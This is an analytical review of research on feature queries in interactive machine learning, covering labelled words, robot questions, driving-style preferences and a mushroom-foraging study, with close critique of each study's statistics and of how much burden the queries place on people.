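The marks were most useful early on. For Hurricane Mitch, five rounds of questions about words gave a clear improvement and ten rounds gave a larger one, but further rounds added little. In the task about cars and motorcycles, the program always asked about "car" eventually, and 70% of the time it did so in the first round. A system could therefore stop asking about words after ten rounds and save the person much time.

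The researchers also ran the simulation on ten news topics, Hurricane Mitch among them, with the words in official topic descriptions in place of the participants' marks. With seven documents, the average F1 score rose from 0.09 to 0.24. But a broader measure of how fast the classifier improved over the first 42 documents fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.11. (On that measure, 0 means learning no faster than from randomly chosen documents, and 1 means matching a classifier trained on 1,000 documents from the start.)

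### Saying which label a word points to

Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, asked people for slightly more. Their programs divided a text into fields, such as the rent, the neighbourhood and the contact details in an apartment advertisement. For each word, the person either named the field it indicated (contact details for "call", rent for "deposit") or skipped it. A word could have two labels, as "included" did, because it occurs both in lists of utilities and in descriptions of the apartment.

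The program turns each answer into a target for its predictions on the unlabelled advertisements. Its predictions for "call" should average close to 100% contact details, and those for "included" should average half and half. The program adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to these targets. One answer therefore affects every advertisement that contains the word, and the program also learns about the words that tend to appear nearby.

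Druck and colleagues watched users work for ten minutes to measure how long answers took. Labelling a word took 4 seconds on average, skipping one took 2 seconds, and labelling running text took 0.7 seconds per word. At that rate, labelling 22 advertisements, or 2,540 words, would take half an hour. A program trained on those labels put 66.1% of words in the right field.

They then simulated ten minutes of work at those speeds, with a labeller that took its answers from the true labels. A second task was to split research references into fields such as author and book title.

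| Ten simulated minutes | Advertisements | References |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling whole texts that the program is unsure about | 57.9% | 83.2% |
| Labelling words that the program is unsure about | 74.6% | 88.1% |
| Labelling the most frequent words | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| Labelling words similar to those already labelled | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| Labelling words that the program is unsure about, with a simpler way of learning from them | 60.8% | 66.2% |

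In both tasks, ten minutes spent labelling well-chosen words gave better results than ten minutes spent labelling whole texts. In the references task, however, two of the other ways of choosing words did worse than labelling whole texts. The worst result for the references, in the last row, came when the program tagged each labelled word with its field and trained on the partly tagged text, which wasted much of the information in the answers. Feature queries can be easy for people to answer and still be a poor use of their time if the program asks about the wrong features or can't make good use of the replies.

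Three real people then spent ten minutes on each kind of labelling, one with the advertisements and two with the references. All three trained better programs by labelling words than by labelling texts. Druck and colleagues also tried a grid that showed related words in groups of five, so people could browse them instead of going through them one by one. The person with the advertisements did slightly worse with the grid than with single words, but the other two did better on at least some measures.

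The ten minutes do not include waiting time. People labelled for two minutes at a time, and the program then took four to six minutes to retrain on word labels, or three to five minutes on text labels. The researchers point out that people can do other things while they wait, but a session with ten minutes of labelling could still take more than half an hour. The researchers report no ratings of effort or frustration.

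*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a free annotation tool that removed most of this delay. Documents appear on the left of the screen, with a button for each topic. On the right, each topic has a column of suggested words, which people click to accept, and a box for typing their own. Settles grouped the words by topic to reduce mental effort, so that someone thinking about baseball can go through "plate", "pitcher" and "bases" without switching topics.

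The tool can retrain in a fraction of a second because its model does little more than count words. It estimates

P(word given topic) = (starting count + occurrences in documents with that topic) / (the same sum over all words)

Every word starts with a count of 1 for each topic, and labeling a word with a topic adds 50 to its count for that topic. If a person labels "inning" as a baseball word before reading any documents, the program acts as if it had seen the word 51 times in messages about baseball and once in messages about hockey. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the two topics are equally common, a message that contains "inning" once is about 51 times as likely to be about baseball as about hockey, judging by that word alone.

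In simulations with the ten best words for each topic and no labelled documents, this method distinguished messages about baseball from those about hockey with 96.9% accuracy. It was only 72.0% accurate at separating favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, where guessing would give about 50%. A few words are almost enough to identify which sport a message is about, but a reviewer can praise the acting in a film they disliked. Judging which of two examples someone prefers is probably more like classifying film reviews.

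More word labels usually helped. In three of the four collections where Settles varied the amounts, 90 extra word labels improved accuracy much more than 100 labelled documents. In the fourth, a collection of Reuters news articles, the extra word labels lowered accuracy. The simulated labeller had to give 100 word labels and ran out of good ones, so it linked "south" to articles on acquisitions and "proven" to articles on gold. Settles expected that real people would stop sooner and label documents instead, which his interface lets them do. A system that required an answer about every feature would remove that choice.

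Settles (2011), in *DUALIST*, the note that announced the tool, reports that real users often reached roughly 90% of the best known accuracy after a few minutes of work. On a task where the best program gets 80% right, that would mean 72%. Settles and Zhu (2012), in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, tried to repeat earlier results with ordinary internet users instead of a few experts. They found that some differences in how people labelled affected the classifier's accuracy, so results from expert users may not hold for everyone.

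The most direct evidence about frustration concerns the interface of DUALIST, which is fast enough to update its suggestions after every click. Users found these updates frustrating because words they were about to label would move or disappear. Settles added a button so that the suggestions change only when the user asks for new ones.

### Three kinds of question from a robot

Words are convenient features because people already understand them. A robot learning to pour may instead represent the task by its joint angles and hand position, which are hard to ask about in plain language. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) borrowed the feature query from the work on document classification and compared it with two other kinds of question.

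| Query | What the robot does | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Carries out a movement and asks if it was right | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | Says yes or no |
| Demonstration | Takes up a starting position and asks to be shown the rest | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | Guides the robot's arm through the task |
| Feature | Asks about one aspect of the task | "Can I pour at different heights?" | Says yes or no |

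Cakmak and Thomaz first studied what people ask when they are the learners, because they suspected that people find it easy to answer the kinds of question they normally ask. Twelve people learned four tasks, such as stacking paper circles into a "sandwich" or tipping a block as if it were a salt shaker. They watched two recorded demonstrations of each task, asked the experimenter at least three questions about it, and then did it themselves. Each person asked roughly 41 questions in a session of around 25 minutes.

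Of these questions, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Feature queries included any question about an aspect of the task in general terms. Of these, 28% were about whether a feature matters ("Does the way in which I grasp this matter?"), 35% were about whether a feature must have a particular value, 27% were about whether it may have one, and 10% were open questions about what values are allowed. So only about 23% of all the questions were about whether a feature matters, the type closest to asking people which features they care about.

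People also kept their questions simple to answer. Yes-or-no questions made up 81% of their questions, and 59% of the feature queries came with a gesture or an action, such as holding the block in several ways while asking about the grip. A robot can likewise tilt a bottle and ask "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" without explaining rotation about an axis.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, an upper-body humanoid robot. They guided its arm through each skill twice and then answered two questions. Simon asked label queries about pouring cereal, demonstration queries about adding salt and feature queries about pouring a soft drink. At the end, participants ranked the three kinds of question. The table shows how many people ranked each kind first or last, and the average times in seconds.

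| Query | Smartest | Least smart | Easiest to answer | Hardest to answer | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | 13 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Thirteen of the 18 people (72%) thought the feature queries were the smartest, and the rankings differed significantly (p = 0.001). One person explained that the question showed an understanding of the task "at a high level, rather than just trajectories". Ten people found label queries the easiest to answer and five chose feature queries, but these rankings did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). With 18 people, there could still be a real difference in either direction. The results don't show that feature queries are easier, which is what the hunch behind the first experiment would lead us to expect.

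Participants' comments suggest why feature queries might be harder. One participant said that the label query had an obvious answer, while the feature query "actually made me think". Another could not answer yes or no to the question about pouring heights, because it depended. To answer a feature query, people have to imagine other ways of doing the task and judge whether those would work too, whereas a label query is about one movement they have just seen. Even so, 15 of the 18 participants answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, compared with 17 for the label queries.

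Feature queries took an average of 7.2 seconds to answer, partly because some people misunderstood them. Four people did not understand the first feature question and one understood neither, so the experimenter had to repeat them. None of the five was a native English speaker. Without these cases, the average falls to 4.1 seconds, close to the 3.3 seconds for label queries. But some of a robot's users will misunderstand its questions, so the time spent repeating questions should count toward the burden.

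People also have to wait while the robot asks. Including that time, a feature query took 16.7 seconds, a label query 17.4 and a demonstration query 31.4. Label queries took about as long as feature queries because Simon had to carry out the whole movement before asking whether it was right, so a faster robot would favour labels.

The design has two weaknesses. Each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, so a participant who found it easy to judge how cereal should pour may have ranked label queries as easy for that reason. The researchers also wrote Simon's questions in advance and trained no model on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the questions people thought smartest taught the robot the most. Participants did not agree on which kind was most informative (p = 0.94). Cakmak and Thomaz recommended that robots mainly use feature queries, but considered them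 the hardest to generate automatically in a form people can understand.

### How people react to constant questions

A learner that needs hundreds of answers has to decide how often to ask. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use coloured paper shapes to teach a robot named Simon concepts such as "house" and "ice cream". A house was a pink triangle on top of a square. Simon requested labels by asking the person to replace one of the two shapes. The person could then say whether the new arrangement was a house, or ignore the request.

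Each participant taught the robot in four sessions. The robot asked no questions in the first session, and the order of the other three varied. In one, it asked a question after every example. In another, it asked only when its rules called for a question, such as after an example that had taught it nothing. In the remaining session, it asked only when the person said "do you have any questions?"

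When the robot asked nothing, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. All three ways of asking produced significantly better learning, with no significant difference between them. People also thought the robot was more intelligent when it asked questions.

Constant questions got the best average rating for ease, though the differences in ease were not significant. One person found this way of teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others felt bombarded or said they had only a minor part in the lesson. On a scale from 1 (the person had complete control) to 7 (the robot did), the average was 4.5, significantly closer to the robot's end than in any other session. Constant questions can therefore reduce effort and still annoy people, and measuring only effort would not reveal the annoyance.

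Most people liked the invited questions best. When they had to choose between inviting questions and letting the robot follow its own rules for asking, two thirds preferred to decide when the robot could ask. They described the exchange as natural, though some complained that inviting each question took longer or that they forgot to do it. A third preferred to let the robot choose when to ask because it was less work.

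People answered a larger share of the questions when the robot asked constantly, though the researchers had expected them to ignore more. This was partly because the other two robots asked more questions they could not learn from, and people often noticed. Among the questions the robot could have learned from, people turned down a larger share when it asked constantly.

Better learning did not make the sessions shorter. People overestimated how much the robot had learned when it asked nothing, and they stopped teaching too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its progress and kept teaching after it had the concept right. A program that can detect when it has learned enough could save people more time by notifying them than by asking questions that are quicker to answer.

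## Driving style: asking which feature explains a preference

In the experiments with documents and with the robot Simon, people answered feature queries alongside labels or demonstrations of single examples. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu and colleagues (2019) attached a feature query to a comparison instead, so their study is a closer test of what the extra question adds. They chose driving style partly because demonstrations can be a poor guide to what a passenger wants. The paper describes an earlier simulator study in which people drove a course and later compared several driving styles, without knowing that one was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and to mistake it for theirs.

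### Seven features and one extra question

The program describes a drive with seven features.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Lane centring | How close the car is to the middle of its lane |
| Road edge | How close it is to the edge of the road |
| Heading | How well it points along the road |
| Other cars | How close it is to other traffic |
| Speed | How fast it goes |
| Right lane | Whether it keeps to the right-hand lane |
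| Reversing | Whether it moves backwards |

Each query shows two simulated drives that start from the same position, with one other car on the road. The researchers prepared about 7,000 such pairs from 40 traffic situations and 19 reward functions, after discarding reward functions that would, for instance, make the car crash. Every drive is the best possible one under some reward function, so a person who picks a drive is in effect picking a style. After choosing, the person also says which feature is most responsible for their preference.

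The program models the chance of naming feature i as proportional to exp(β × wᵢ × |fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)|). As printed, this formula works only for positive weights, and most drivers would put a negative weight on closeness to other cars. If that weight is −1, the clips differ by 0.5 on closeness and β is 3.8, then closeness gets exp(−1.9), or 0.15, while a feature the driver doesn't care about gets exp(0), or 1. Under this formula, someone who hates tailgating would rarely give it as the reason. This is probably a slip, because the formula the researchers used to fit real answers avoids the problem by ignoring the sign of the weight as well as the sign of the difference.

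A feature's formula can also fail to capture what its name suggests. According to Basu, the road-edge feature in this study had the same value just outside the road as just inside it, and she corrected it in later work. A person who names "road edge" presumably means that the car should stay on the road, but the program would learn something slightly different.

### One answer in numbers

The program starts with a belief about which weights the person has and updates it after each query:

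new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(choice given w) × P(named feature given w)

Suppose there are three features and three possible drivers, each of whom puts a weight of 1.0 on a different favourite feature and 0.2 on the other two. In clip A the car is faster. In clip B it leaves a wider gap and keeps closer to the centre of its lane. The clips differ by 0.5 on each feature, and higher is better on all of them. The gap driver and the centring driver both score B higher by 0.5, and the speed driver scores A higher by 0.3. The coefficients, 5.65 for the choice and 3.8 for the named feature, come from the pilot study. The person picks B and names the gap.

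| | Speed driver | Gap driver | Centring driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of picking B | 16% | 94% | 94% |
| Belief after the choice | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| Chance of naming the gap | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Belief after both answers | 3% | 80% | 17% |

Choosing B nearly rules out the speed driver but doesn't distinguish between the other two, who would both pick B for different reasons. The named feature does. A second comparison could too, if the program found a pair in which one clip has a wide gap and the other has good lane centring, but the person would have to watch two more clips.

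### Which pair to show

The program picks the pair that it expects to remove the most volume. For each possible answer, it averages the chance of that answer over everything it still believes possible. An answer with average chance p removes a volume of 1 − p, and the score of a pair is the expected value of this:

score = sum over all answers of p × (1 − p)

In the example, the answer "B, because of the gap" has an average chance of 27%, so it removes 0.73. Over all six possible answers, the pair scores 0.78, compared with 0.43 without the feature query.

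Two identical clips would score higher than this useful pair. All six answers would be equally likely, giving a score of 0.83, but the reply would provide no information. A year later, Bıyık and colleagues proved that this flaw exists for plain comparisons, and the arithmetic is the same when a feature query is added. The program presumably avoided the worst cases because it drew from a fixed set of pairs, each built from two different reward functions, but it would still tend to favour pairs with small differences.

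### Simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers whose true weights they knew. They used 20 sets of weights and compared the results of plain and feature-augmented comparison queries after the same number of each.

With drivers who never made a mistake, the augmented queries did significantly better on all four measures. By the reported test statistics, the type of query accounts for about a third of the remaining variation in how much probability the program gave to the exact true weights, but only about 1% for regret, the reward lost by driving according to the learned weights. The extra answers greatly raised the probability the program gave to the right weights but improved the resulting drives much less. This is plausible because plain comparisons are already good evidence when drivers make no mistakes.

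The researchers then simulated noisy drivers, with 100 runs for each set of weights and query type. The augmented queries again did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But with about 100,000 data points, even a tiny difference would be.

They also tested simulated drivers who were much worse or much better at naming features than the program assumed. The program used a coefficient of 2.5 for this ability, while the drivers ranged from 0.01 (nearly random) to 30 (nearly perfect). The results ranged from about as good as with plain comparisons to about as good as with flawless feature answers. So a person who named features at random would waste their effort but do little harm to the model. The drivers made no errors in their comparisons in this test, which may have limited the harm.

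An assumed coefficient of 2.5 is lower than the 3.8 that the pilot users' feature answers suggested, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating the coefficient is particularly harmful, because the program then gives careless answers too much weight.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

Sometimes no single feature explains a preference, so Basu and colleagues let people skip the feature query, and the program then learns only from the comparison. They assumed that people skip when every feature is about equally likely to be the answer. With seven features, equal chances would be about 14% each, and they took a margin of 6.6 percentage points from a pilot study. A simulated driver therefore skipped when every feature had a chance between about 8% and 21%.

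The researchers compared three versions, using one simulated driver and averaging over 100 runs of 40 queries.

| Version | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of weights close to them |
|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Skipping allowed | 0.016 | 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Skipping allowed and built into query selection | 0.003 | 0.23 |

(The paper gives both 0.8 and 0.9 for the same result. The numbers in the first column are small because many similar sets of weights share the probability.)

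Allowing people to skip helped a little. In the third version, the program also predicted which pairs people would skip and tried to avoid them. Surprisingly, this did about as poorly as using no feature queries at all, even though it should have produced better questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping, but they don't say exactly how.

The scoring rule may explain this, since it favours pairs whose answers are hard to predict. If the program avoids pairs in which all the features are equally likely answers, the next-highest scores may go to pairs just outside the skipping range, where one feature has a 22% chance of being the answer and the others about 13% each. The simulated driver would then answer instead of skipping, but nearly at random. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. If it is right, information gain should avoid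 the problem, since it subtracts the person's own uncertainty.

The result supports giving real users a skip button without trying to predict who will press it. The button doesn't remove all of the effort, because people may have to think about a question before they realise they can't answer it. The result also comes from only one simulated driver, which is weak evidence for any rule about skipping.

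### Whether naming a reason makes the choice more accurate

The most interesting result for label quality is that the pilot users' comparison coefficient was 1.6 without a feature query and 5.65 with one. This difference surprised Basu and colleagues. They had first estimated each user's true weights, then fitted the coefficients to answers about new pairs.

If one drive is better than the other by 0.5, people pick the better one 69% of the time with a coefficient of 1.6 and 94% of the time with a coefficient of 5.65. The table shows how much this difference would affect the information gained per query, in bits, in the example with three drivers.

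| What the program learns from | Comparison coefficient | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| Comparison and named feature | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Comparison only | 5.65 | 0.49 |
| Comparison and named feature | 5.65 | 0.75 |

The third row is the most striking. If the feature query really makes people choose this much more accurately, a program could ignore the named feature and still learn about eight times as much from each comparison, which would help justify the effort of answering the query.

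The effect may be smaller than it appears. Basu and colleagues caution that the two methods selected different pairs. When the program planned to ask about features, it chose pairs with small overall differences confined to very few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare. Bıyık and colleagues' experiment supports this caution, since changing only the selection rule changed how easy people found their choices.

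The small differences cause another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The coefficient measures accuracy relative to the size of the reward gap, so it can rise even when people get no more answers right. If people pick the better drive 80% of the time in both conditions, the fitted coefficient is 1.6 when the drives differ by 0.87 in reward, but about 5.6 when they differ by only 0.25. Basu and colleagues don't report the percentage of correct answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the smaller reward gaps. The "true" weights in the calculation were also estimates, based on only a few people.

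The values used in the simulation are also unclear. According to the text, the simulated drivers compared more accurately when they also answered feature queries, as in the pilot study. But the caption of the paper's Figure 4 appears to reverse the values, giving a coefficient of 5 for plain comparisons and 2 for augmented ones, and the dissertation repeats the caption unchanged. If the caption is only mislabelled, part of the augmented queries' advantage in the simulation came from assuming that people compare better when they also name a feature. If the simulation used the caption's values, the augmented queries did better despite noisier comparisons, which would be a stronger result.

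Still, thinking about features plausibly helps people compare. Most of the pilot users seemed to think so, rating the statement that feature queries improved their ability to compare at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Bıyık and colleagues apparently expected something similar, since they had participants rank the features before making any comparisons to encourage consistent answers. If a ranking at the start is enough, it would take much less effort than answering a feature query after every pair.

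A cleaner test would show everyone the same pairs and ask only half the participants for a reason, but Basu and colleagues did not run one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have since separated two related influences, which pairs the robot tends to choose and whether it tells people what to focus on, and found that each one helps. However, their robot names the feature, so the person doesn't have to work out a reason.

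A system may also be able to choose easier pairs without asking people a second question. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave each pair a penalty that was smallest when the clips differed mainly in one feature. If easier pairs explain most of the pilot result, a rule like this could provide much of the benefit.

### Ten students and their cars

The 10 participants in the main user study were undergraduate and graduate students with at least a year of driving experience. They received 20 queries of each type and could skip any they were unsure about. They then compared and rated the resulting drives in 10 new traffic situations.

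The ten participants chose the drive from the augmented queries 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They also rated those drives significantly higher on all four questionnaire statements: the drive matched what they wanted, it matched what they expected, they would like to ride in the car, and it struck the right balance between safety and efficiency. Because each person judged ten situations, these results are weaker evidence than 100 independent judgements would be.

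The result is good evidence that named features, possibly more accurate comparisons, and a different choice of pairs together work better for the same number of queries. But we can't tell from the study how much each contributed. The result also doesn't depend on people giving their real reasons, because a named feature is useful to the program if it leads to a car that the person prefers, even if it wasn't quite why they picked the clip. Research on buying decisions bears on whether people give their real reasons, which is a separate question.

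After the study, participants rated five statements about the feature queries on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Answering them was useful | 5.8 |
| They made the car's workings more transparent | 5.9 |
| They improved my ability to compare | 6.3 |
| The method that used them was annoying | Not given separately |
| I liked not having to answer them | Not given separately |
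| All statements together | 6.0 |

The missing ratings can be estimated if the overall average weights all five statements equally. Five statements averaging 6.0 add up to 30, and the three known averages add up to 18, which leaves 12 for the two negative statements, or an average of 6. Basu and colleagues describe the experience as positive, so they must have reversed the scale for those two. On the original scale, their average would be about 2, meaning that people disagreed both that the method was annoying and that they liked being spared the questions.

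The last statement is a little uncertain. According to the text, participants agreed that they would help the car by answering feature queries "even if it was extra work", but this doesn't match the printed statement.

Participants also found the car that asked about features more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. As with Simon, though, these ratings are poor evidence that its questions took little effort to answer.

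### What the extra question cost

Basu and colleagues set out to show that augmented queries teach a program more, and they did not measure burden in any detail. They report no answering times. They also did not ask for matching ratings of the plain comparisons, so a low annoyance score for feature queries can't show whether people found them more or less annoying than comparisons alone.

The equal budget of 20 queries also favours augmented queries, because 20 of them require up to 40 answers, while 20 plain queries require 20. Given equal time, people would have answered more plain comparisons than augmented ones.

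Times from other experiments give a rough idea of how many more. White and colleagues reported 6.9 seconds per comparison, and people took 4.1 to 7.2 seconds to answer Simon's feature queries. At those speeds, 20 augmented queries would take 220 to 282 seconds, enough time for 32 to 41 plain comparisons. However, those comparisons involved very short clips. If watching and comparing two drives takes 20 seconds and naming a feature takes another 5, the same 20 queries would take as long as 25 plain comparisons. A feature query adds proportionally less time when the clips are longer, because the person has already watched them.

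A fair test would therefore compare 20 augmented queries with somewhere between 25 and 41 plain comparisons. Basu and colleagues don't report how many plain comparisons it would take to match the augmented model, and the real drivers in their study never answered more than 20 queries of either type. More plain comparisons might overcome the augmented model's 74% to 26% advantage, but nobody knows whether ten more would be enough.

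None of these estimates includes the time people need to learn what the seven features mean. The researchers say participants were comfortable with the queries despite their limited technical background, but they were students who could drive, and most of the features were familiar from everyday driving. A program that learns its features from raw data may have none a person could name. Basu and colleagues see this as the main limitation of their approach.

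Basu writes in the dissertation that the number of questions should depend on how many a person can answer reliably without cognitive overload. The driving study doesn't establish that number for either type of query. To compare the burden directly, researchers need to time people as they answer each type and then ask them the same questions about frustration and effort, as Peng and colleagues later did in their mushroom study.

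## Mushroom foraging: a direct test of frustration, effort and time

Basu and colleagues asked drivers how they felt about feature queries, but not about plain comparisons. Peng and colleagues asked about both in a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. Separate groups answered plain comparisons, comparisons with a question about every feature, or comparisons with a description in words, and everyone rated the experience on the same scales. Questions about every feature frustrated people more than comparisons alone did. Descriptions did not significantly increase frustration, difficulty or time, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

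### Learning from both kinds of answer

The mushrooms have six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Smell, for example, can be stinky, neutral or pleasant. Tastiness is again a weighted sum of these features, and the program has to learn the weights from people's answers.

It does this by reducing a loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the answers people actually gave. For one answer, the loss is −ln(probability of that answer). Peng and colleagues add up the losses for whole mushrooms and for single features separately, then mix the two:

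total loss = (1 − m) × comparison loss + m × feature loss

The mixing weight m runs from 0 to 1. (In the paper its symbol is β, but it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

Suppose a person prefers mushroom A to mushroom B, and also prefers A's colour and weight. Here are invented numbers for a half-trained model.

| Question | Model's score for A minus B | Chance the model gives to "A" | Loss |
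|---|---|---|---|
| Which mushroom? | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Which colour? | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Which weight? | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |

The model already predicts the overall choice, so a program that learned only from comparisons would correct little. The feature answers show that the model has the preference about weight reversed and gets the overall choice right only because of colour. With m = 0.5, the total loss is 0.88, and more than half of it comes from the mistake about weight.

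Peng and colleagues tried several values of m and got the best results at 0.5. Even at that value, six feature answers together can count six times as much as the choice between the mushrooms, because the feature loss has one term per feature.

Feature answers, as the paper defines them, show that green tastes better than red, but not how much colour matters compared with smell. The program has to learn that from comparisons between whole mushrooms, or from people saying which features were important.

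### Swapping the features that people leave out

People can give that information in a description, and the program applies pragmatic inference to what they don't mention. In the paper's example, mushroom A has the values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2). A person prefers A and says the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the important one. The program swaps the values of the second feature to make a new pair, (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records (0, 2) as the preferred mushroom.

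The first training step shows why this helps. When both weights are zero, training on a pair moves them in proportion to the winner's values minus the loser's. The original pair moves them in the direction (−10, −1), which alone would make both weights negative. The swapped pair moves them in the direction (−10, +1). The two add up to (−20, 0), so the weight on the second feature stays at zero.

The number of extra pairs grows quickly with the number of features a person leaves out. The table assumes people mention exactly the features that matter. The last column is lower because two random mushrooms share a value on any given feature a third of the time, and swapping identical values changes nothing.

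| Features that matter | Features left out | Most extra pairs | Average extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5 | 31 | 11.9 |
| 3 of 6 | 3 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 31 extra pairs all restate one claim, that the other five features made no difference, so they don't count as 31 new pieces of evidence. A person who names some subset of six features gives at most about 6 bits of information. If the claim is wrong, all 31 pairs push the model in the wrong direction.

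Peng and colleagues considered a bolder version that would give the unmentioned features any possible value, not just the values in the pair. With five features left out, one answer would then yield up to 59,048 extra pairs. But this version assumes that an unmentioned feature never matters. Someone comparing two equally heavy mushrooms has no reason to mention weight, but may still care about it a lot. Swapping is safer because it leaves the weight in that pair unchanged.

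### Simulated foragers and real flight descriptions

The researchers first tested the method on simulated people who answered every question correctly. They created two reward functions that depended on a single feature, two that depended on three and two that depended on all six, and trained each model five times. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the truly best mushroom.

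For all three kinds of reward function, the program learned fastest from comparisons, feature answers and descriptions together, and slowest from comparisons alone. Leaving out either the feature answers or the descriptions made the results only slightly worse. The advantage over plain comparisons was largest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of extra pairs. Peng and colleagues think most real preferences depend on few features. They present the results as curves without listing the values, so it is hard to tell how many comparisons the richer answers saved.

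Peng and colleagues report that descriptions helped with every kind of reward function, which is puzzling for the case where all six features matter. An error-free person would name all six, leaving nothing to swap, so descriptions should add nothing. Perhaps some of the six weights were zero, since zero was among the values a weight could take.

The measure of accuracy can also rise just because the model becomes more confident. If the best mushroom scores one point more than its only rival, the model gives it a 73% chance, and doubling every weight raises this to 88% without changing the ranking. Swapping supplies many more training pairs that agree with one another, so some of the improvement may be extra confidence. The paper doesn't report how often the model ranked the best mushroom first.

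To test the method with real language, the researchers used descriptions that people had typed for a 2022 flight-booking study by Lin and colleagues. Each flight has eight features: its price, the number of stops, the longest stop, how long before a meeting it arrives, and four that indicate the airline. GPT-4 read each description and marked each feature as relevant or not. Across 20 reward functions, the program again learned faster than from comparisons alone.

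This is a harder test of pragmatic inference because people can leave out features that matter to them. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", which covers two of the eight features. If the program treats the other six as irrelevant, it can create up to 63 extra pairs, and any of the six that did matter will lose influence. The average result was still good, so such omissions were either uncommon or not very harmful.

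The flight results can't show whether descriptions help more when fewer features matter, because Peng and colleagues report one average for all 20 reward functions. Each feature's weight was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. If all five values were equally likely, about 6.4 of the eight features would matter on average, so a complete description would leave few features to swap.

Some swaps also produce impossible flights. If the program swaps the values for Delta but not for American, it may create a flight with two airlines and another with none. A weighted sum can score them anyway, but a more complex reward model might learn something odd from them.

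### Thirty-six people and 30 pairs each

For the user study, the researchers recruited 36 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and assigned 12 to each kind of query. Participants spoke English as their main language, lived mostly in the United Kingdom or the United States, and had an approval rate above 95% on the site. They earned $16 an hour.

Participants first learned to read a reward function and use it to calculate a mushroom's tastiness. They then judged 30 pairs of mushrooms, five for each of the six reward functions from the simulation, with the relevant function in front of them.

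| Group | Choices between mushrooms | Feature preferences | Descriptions | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Feature | 30 | Up to 180 | 0 | Up to 210 |
| Description | 30 | Unclear, up to 180 | 30 | 60 to 240 |

When models were trained on these answers, the query types ranked much as they had in the simulation. Models trained on the description group's answers did best, especially when few features mattered. This is encouraging because real people make mistakes, but as in the driving study, comparing query types at an equal number of pairs favours the richer ones. Every choice between mushrooms had a correct answer, so the researchers could have counted how often each group chose correctly, but they report results only for the trained models. The study therefore doesn't show whether thinking about features makes people choose more accurately, as it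 seemed to for Basu and colleagues' pilot users.

At the end, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, about whether choosing the best mushroom was challenging, whether they could communicate the best mushroom accurately, whether describing their preferences was easy, and whether they felt frustrated. The researchers also recorded the total time. They compared the feature group and the description group with the comparison group using t-tests, which divide the difference between two averages by its standard error.

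| Outcome | Feature group | Description group |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | t = −3.07, p = 0.01 | t = −0.87, p = 0.19 |
| Ease of describing preferences | t = 2.31, p = 0.02 | t = 0.16, p = 0.43 |
| Total time | t = −1.86, p = 0.03 | t = −0.24, p = 0.41 |
| Communicating the best mushroom | t = −1.81, p = 0.08 | t = 0.29, p = 0.77 |

A negative t means that the average was higher than in the comparison group. The feature group was therefore more frustrated, took longer and found it harder to describe its preferences. The description group leaned the same way on all three, but not significantly. (The paper lists the two results in the last row without saying which group each belongs to. The table assumes that the feature group comes first.)

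If the signs in the last row mean the same thing as in the others, the group with t = −1.81 felt better able to communicate the best mushroom than the comparison group. The difference isn't statistically significant, and Peng and colleagues don't discuss it. But it would make sense for people to find feature questions tiresome and still feel that their answers conveyed more.

### Checking the statistics

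The published statistics contain several errors, but none overturns the main finding about frustration. The paper reports 11 degrees of freedom for its tests, which would be correct if 12 people had each tried both kinds of query. The study used two separate groups of 12, which gives 12 + 12 − 2 = 22. Most of the p-values fit 22 better, so the calculations were probably right and the 11 was a reporting error.

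Peng and colleagues describe the tests as one-tailed, meaning that they look for a difference in only one direction. But the p-values for communicating accurately, 0.08 and 0.77, are two-tailed. The 0.01 for frustration also looks two-tailed, since a one-tailed test with 22 degrees of freedom would give 0.003. The other p-values are one-tailed, or close to it. If every test is two-tailed, the feature group's extra time has a p-value of 0.08 and is no longer significant.

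The paper also labels two different results Q2, one about communicating accurately and one about describing preferences. The result about describing preferences must belong to the third statement, because the wording matches and a positive t there means the feature group found it less easy.

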